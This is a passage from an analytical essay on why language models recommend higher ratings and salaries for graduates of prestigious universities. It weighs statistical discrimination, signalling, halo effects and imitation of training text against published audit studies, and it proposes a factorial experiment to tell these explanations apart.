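The same models also gave harsh judgments of a hypothetical person who had used the gender averages in the same way, harsher than those of human participants. A model can therefore use a group average and still produce output that condemns doing so, which makes asking a chatbot whether a candidate's university should matter a poor way to find out whether it affects the chatbot's ratings.

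A model may also not have one settled belief about Harvard graduates. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above various thresholds. The answers usually contradicted one another when they asked about each event in a separate conversation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were inconsistent in only 10 percent of cases when they asked about all the events in one conversation. Audits usually put each candidate in a fresh conversation, where the model's assumptions about a university may vary the most.

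### What the model never finds out

Employer learning is missing from the advice models give to both recruiters and graduates. A model with fixed weights gives the next recruiter the same advice regardless of how the last hire turned out. If a graduate asks for too much, loses the offer and tells the chatbot, that won't change what it tells the next graduate.

A recruiter could supply the missing outcomes by pasting in past employees' performance reviews and universities. The protein results suggest that a reasoning model could make good use of such a record if the numbers were clear. But the recruiter would be the one learning from past hires, while the model did the calculations, and the record would affect only conversations that included it. Developers could also train a model on hiring outcomes, though none of the models in these audits is known to have learned about universities that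 way.

If a model's training text exaggerates the abilities of Harvard graduates, then without feedback the model will keep exaggerating them until a developer changes its weights or a user corrects it in a prompt.

### Applicants who respond

Signalling theory describes a market in which both sides adjust. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) sets out the usual equilibrium condition, that neither the applicant nor the recruiter could do better by changing only their own behavior. A paired-prompt audit has no such equilibrium because its candidates are invented, never chose a university, and can't react to the model's answer.

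Real students responded to employers before anyone wrote the prompt. If signalling made Harvard's name informative, text about Harvard graduates will reflect that, and a model can learn the pattern. Signalling would then explain why the pattern exists, and statistical discrimination would describe how the model uses it.

The difference matters when a signal stops working. On the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, tailoring an application to the job used to take effort, and employers were willing to pay more for workers who did it. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that this willingness disappeared after language models made tailoring easy. They estimate that in a market where written applications no longer reveal ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

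*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines what happened when a job platform gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailored letters and callbacks immediately fell by 52 percent, and by more among experienced employers. Employers also began to rely more on workers' job histories. A model trained on older advice could keep rewarding tailored letters long after employers had stopped, just as it could keep rewarding a university that had lowered its standards.

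If most employers used models that favored the same universities, applicants would have a reason to attend those universities, and the models' preferences could become a real signalling system. Models seem to agree more after post-training. In the hiring experiment by Bone and colleagues, the share of applicants whom all the models rejected rose from 5.6 percent with base models to 17.3 percent with post-trained ones. The researchers think the agreement came mainly from qualifications such as skills and degree subjects, and they didn't vary the university.

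A signalling system would require more than agreement between models. Applicants would have to discover what the models reward, and able applicants would have to find it easier to obtain than others do. Someone would also have to keep checking whether it still indicated ability, and adjust the models if it didn't. Patty and Penn argue in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* that judgments about an algorithm's fairness should consider how people change in response to it. For universities, personal advice could produce that response. A chatbot might steer students toward famous universities while another copy steers recruiters toward those universities' graduates.

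### A rule learned from text

Statistical discrimination requires only that a model has learned from text that graduates of some universities tend to be stronger, and that it relies on this more when the prompt reveals less about the individual. It doesn't require a payoff, memory of past hires or responsive applicants.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that models behave this way, though they studied race, gender and disability. Some of their candidate profiles listed no work experience and also left out the general skills that a job would have revealed. When this information was missing, models penalized women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more, which lowered these groups' relative hiring rates by about 5 to 7 percent. Post-training introduced these extra penalties. A person who made up for the missing information with low expectations of each group would produce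 the same pattern, which Wang and colleagues call consistent with statistical discrimination. They leave open whether the expectations are accurate.

However, the same models favored women and Black candidates overall. In the standard theory, better information removes the disadvantage of a group with a lower average but doesn't turn it into an advantage. Wang and colleagues therefore point to a second inference, that a candidate who achieved the same things despite more obstacles must be more able. Because one inference lowers a group's ratings and the other raises them, the theory can fit almost any result. The second inference would help the Bridgewater State graduate, whose good record is more surprising than a Harvard graduate's.

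A simple scoring rule could also look like statistical discrimination. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a weighted sum of a freelancer's attributes accounted for 90 percent of the variation in Gemini's scores. Statistical discrimination also uses a weighted sum, but the weight on the group should fall as information about the individual becomes more reliable. A model that always added a fixed number of points for Harvard would fit a weighted sum equally well. We can't tell from the 90 percent figure which rule Gemini used, because the weight on education was so small that changing it would hardly affect the total.

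A model can also learn a preference from text without any belief behind it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave reports of what other people had done to ChatGPT-4o and Qwen. The models tended to follow the crowd even when the reports clearly contained no information about what those people preferred. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about human biases can become self-fulfilling, because models imitate the behavior that the papers describe. If that happens in training, models might have learned to favor Harvard from articles about Gaddis's experiment, even articles that criticized employers for doing so. The callback experiments would then predict the models' behavior partly because articles about the experiments had helped cause it.

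### Forecasting pay and valuing a graduate

A model can recommend a higher salary for a Harvard graduate without rating the graduate more highly. Similarly, an estate agent may suggest a higher asking price for a house near a good school because she expects buyers to pay it, even if she thinks the house is overpriced. If ChatGPT recommends higher salaries for Harvard graduates in this way, statistical discrimination could explain employers' behavior, and the model would only be predicting that behavior.

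This is a plausible account of the 2024 results, because naming Harvard raised both the graduate's request and the manager's offer. But at least one model's recommendations must have been far from the going rate. Geiger and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended salaries about $34,000 higher to graduates, and $16,000 higher to hiring managers, than the version of GPT-3.5 released eleven months earlier. They cite official statistics showing that pay for service workers in information industries rose by about 2 percent over the same period.

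A model could misjudge the general level of pay and still be right about the difference between universities. Checking that difference would require data on Google's actual offers to otherwise similar graduates, and little of it is public. The elite firms that Rivera studied didn't vary starting salaries by university. If Google works the same way, a Harvard premium of $7,000 is a bad forecast of the offer, even if Google prefers to hire Harvard graduates.

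The same ambiguity affects selector advice. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that Gemini's hiring probabilities could include the freelancer's chance of accepting the project. A recruiter usually wants to know whom to interview, and a prediction of other recruiters' choices would be misleading because it would repeat their mistakes.

Models can give different answers when asked for an average and when asked for the first number that comes to mind. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 about an invented hobby called "glubbing" and listed how many hours a week each of 100 people spent on it. When asked for the average, GPT-4 gave a figure close to the true one. But when the prompt also described either more glubbing or less glubbing as healthy and asked for the first number that came to mind, the answers shifted toward the healthy end.

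The same researchers report a similar shift for familiar topics, where the spontaneous number lay on the ideal side of the average in 24 of 36 cases. That result is less convincing, because many of the spontaneous answers were close to 3 whatever the question. For calories in a day, GPT-4 gave an average of 2,400, an ideal of 2,000 and a spontaneous answer of 3.7. The invented hobby is better evidence that the answer to a vague question can mix what is typical with what is good. "What should my opening offer be?" is vague in this way, because answering it requires both a prediction about the employer and a recommendation to the user.

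### Names that shouldn't help

Hogwarts is the most obvious problem for statistical discrimination, because it has no graduates and so no group average. The best reply is that the models were playing along with a joke, since a reader who accepts that Hogwarts exists might also accept that its graduates are remarkable. If the models confused the fraudulent Cambridge State with the University of Cambridge, they were discriminating statistically but using the wrong group's average.

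The three invented colleges other than Hogwarts fit the theory surprisingly well. Someone who knows nothing about a college should assume that it is typical. On average, they lowered the recommended salary by $453, $1,198 and $1,400, while the median real university lowered it by $742.

Signalling and statistical discrimination explain the result for an invented degree subject less well. Geiger and colleagues gave some graduates a degree in "Xyzzy", which lowered the recommendation by about $2,000 compared with naming no subject. The 17 real subjects lowered it more, by about $6,100 on average. However, Xyzzy is a magic word from an early computer game, so the models may have associated it with computing, which they rewarded.

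In the business-loan scenarios of Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, a more prestigious university raised the score by 0.278 points out of 10, which they regard as unjustified. Statistical discrimination can explain this effect, because lenders want to predict repayment, and graduates of prestigious universities may earn more or have richer families to help them. Many people would still consider such discrimination unfair. The effect would be evidence against this explanation only if it persisted when the application already included reliable information about income, debts and the business.

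A halo effect, in which admiration for one thing about a person spreads to unrelated judgments, would explain the loans without any belief about repayment. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested for this effect by adding a sentence to a description of a business model, saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed it. A famous backer changed the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. This demonstrates a halo effect only if the backer's name has no bearing on the judgment. The paper treats the added sentence as irrelevant, but successful investors may be better than average at spotting good businesses.

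The last problem for these explanations is an effect that remains when the model has full information. *Prestige over merit* seems to show one in the small gap in scores for identical papers. If the model could see exactly how good each paper was, the university's name would add no information about quality.

Reading a manuscript doesn't show whether its author handled the data carefully, and GPT-4o-mini may not be a good judge of what it reads, so the university could still serve as a clue. Human reviewers also favor prestigious authors whose manuscripts they have read. The paper cites a randomized trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities reduced acceptances for those at top universities. The same effect in GPT-4o-mini therefore doesn't show that models respond to universities differently from people. Stronger evidence would be a model giving a multiple-choice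 test a higher score when Harvard's name was on it, even though the model had the answer key.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying the university, the quality of the information, the task and the question. Each candidate would have attended Harvard, Bridgewater State, an invented college with an ordinary name, or an invented college whose name resembles a famous one. Every candidate would have a skills score of 70, based on a ten-minute quiz in the thin record and on the average of fifty supervised tasks like those in the job in the full record. The score would therefore be more reliable in the full record but no more favorable.

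Half the prompts would also state that graduates of the candidate's university average 50 on the test, with the same figure used for all four universities. This copies the correction that Bohren and colleagues gave the employers in their study.

In the relevant task, the model would judge the candidate for a programming job. In the irrelevant task, it would rate a soup recipe the candidate had written, with the full recipe in the prompt. For each task, the model would make a forecast in response to some prompts, such as the percentage of employers who would interview the candidate. In response to the others, it would rate from 0 to 100 how strongly this recruiter should want to interview the candidate, regardless of what other employers would do.

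The table shows what each explanation predicts about Harvard's lead over Bridgewater State.

| Explanation | Same average stated for both | More reliable record | Soup recipe | Forecast or recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group averages | Lead disappears | Lead shrinks toward zero | No lead | Lead in both |
| General praise | Lead remains | Lead remains | Lead remains | Lead in both |
| Forecasting employers | Lead remains if employers don't know the averages | Lead shrinks only if employers' preference would | Lead only if real tasters would show one | Lead in the forecast only |
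| Copying recruiters' advice | Lead remains | Lead shrinks only if it does in recruiters' advice | No lead | Lead in the recommendation, and perhaps in the forecast |

The invented colleges add two checks. If the model uses group averages, the ordinary invented name should score about as well as a typical real college. If the other invented name does much better, the auditor can ask the model about that college in the same conversation. A description of the famous university would suggest that the model confused the two, while a reply that the college doesn't seem to exist would suggest that it was responding to the sound of the name or role-playing.

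Salary advice needs slightly different questions. A hiring manager could ask what the graduate's work would be worth to the firm and, separately, what the firm will have to pay. A model that only forecasts pay should add a Harvard premium to its answer about pay but not to its answer about worth. A graduate could ask what salary the employer will eventually agree to and, separately, what salary to request first.

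The model should state its forecast as a percentage, because models are bad at acting as one random employer after another. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even choice between options, models gave the same option more than 94 percent of the time, so a hundred simulated employers might all make the same decision.

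The model should also score candidates one at a time. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to choose between two résumés, two of the models chose the weaker one more than half the time if the stronger came first. Any question about the university's average should come after the rating. In the hospital experiment, Claude was 100 percent certain in every session that first asked how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. When that question came last, its median answer was 95 percent.

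The experiment would be feasible. Suppose Harvard's lead with the thin record is 3 points out of 100, similar to MIT's lead over Framingham State, and varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 10 points. The auditor would need about 700 candidates to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the full record halves the lead. With 64 combinations of conditions, that makes 44,800 prompts per model, less than half the number Geiger and colleagues sent to each version of ChatGPT.

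None of these conditions tests signalling as a whole, because invented candidates can't decide whether a degree is worth getting. But the auditor could test whether the model treats Harvard's name as evidence about the kind of people Harvard admits, as signalling theory suggests employers should. This requires adding a candidate who was admitted to Harvard but chose to study at Bridgewater State, like some of the students Dale and Krueger studied. The candidate should score almost as well as a Harvard graduate if the model rewards admission, but close to other Bridgewater State graduates if it rewards teaching. Because the word "Harvard" might raise the score by itself, the auditor should also include a Bridgewater State graduate who merely grew up near Harvard.
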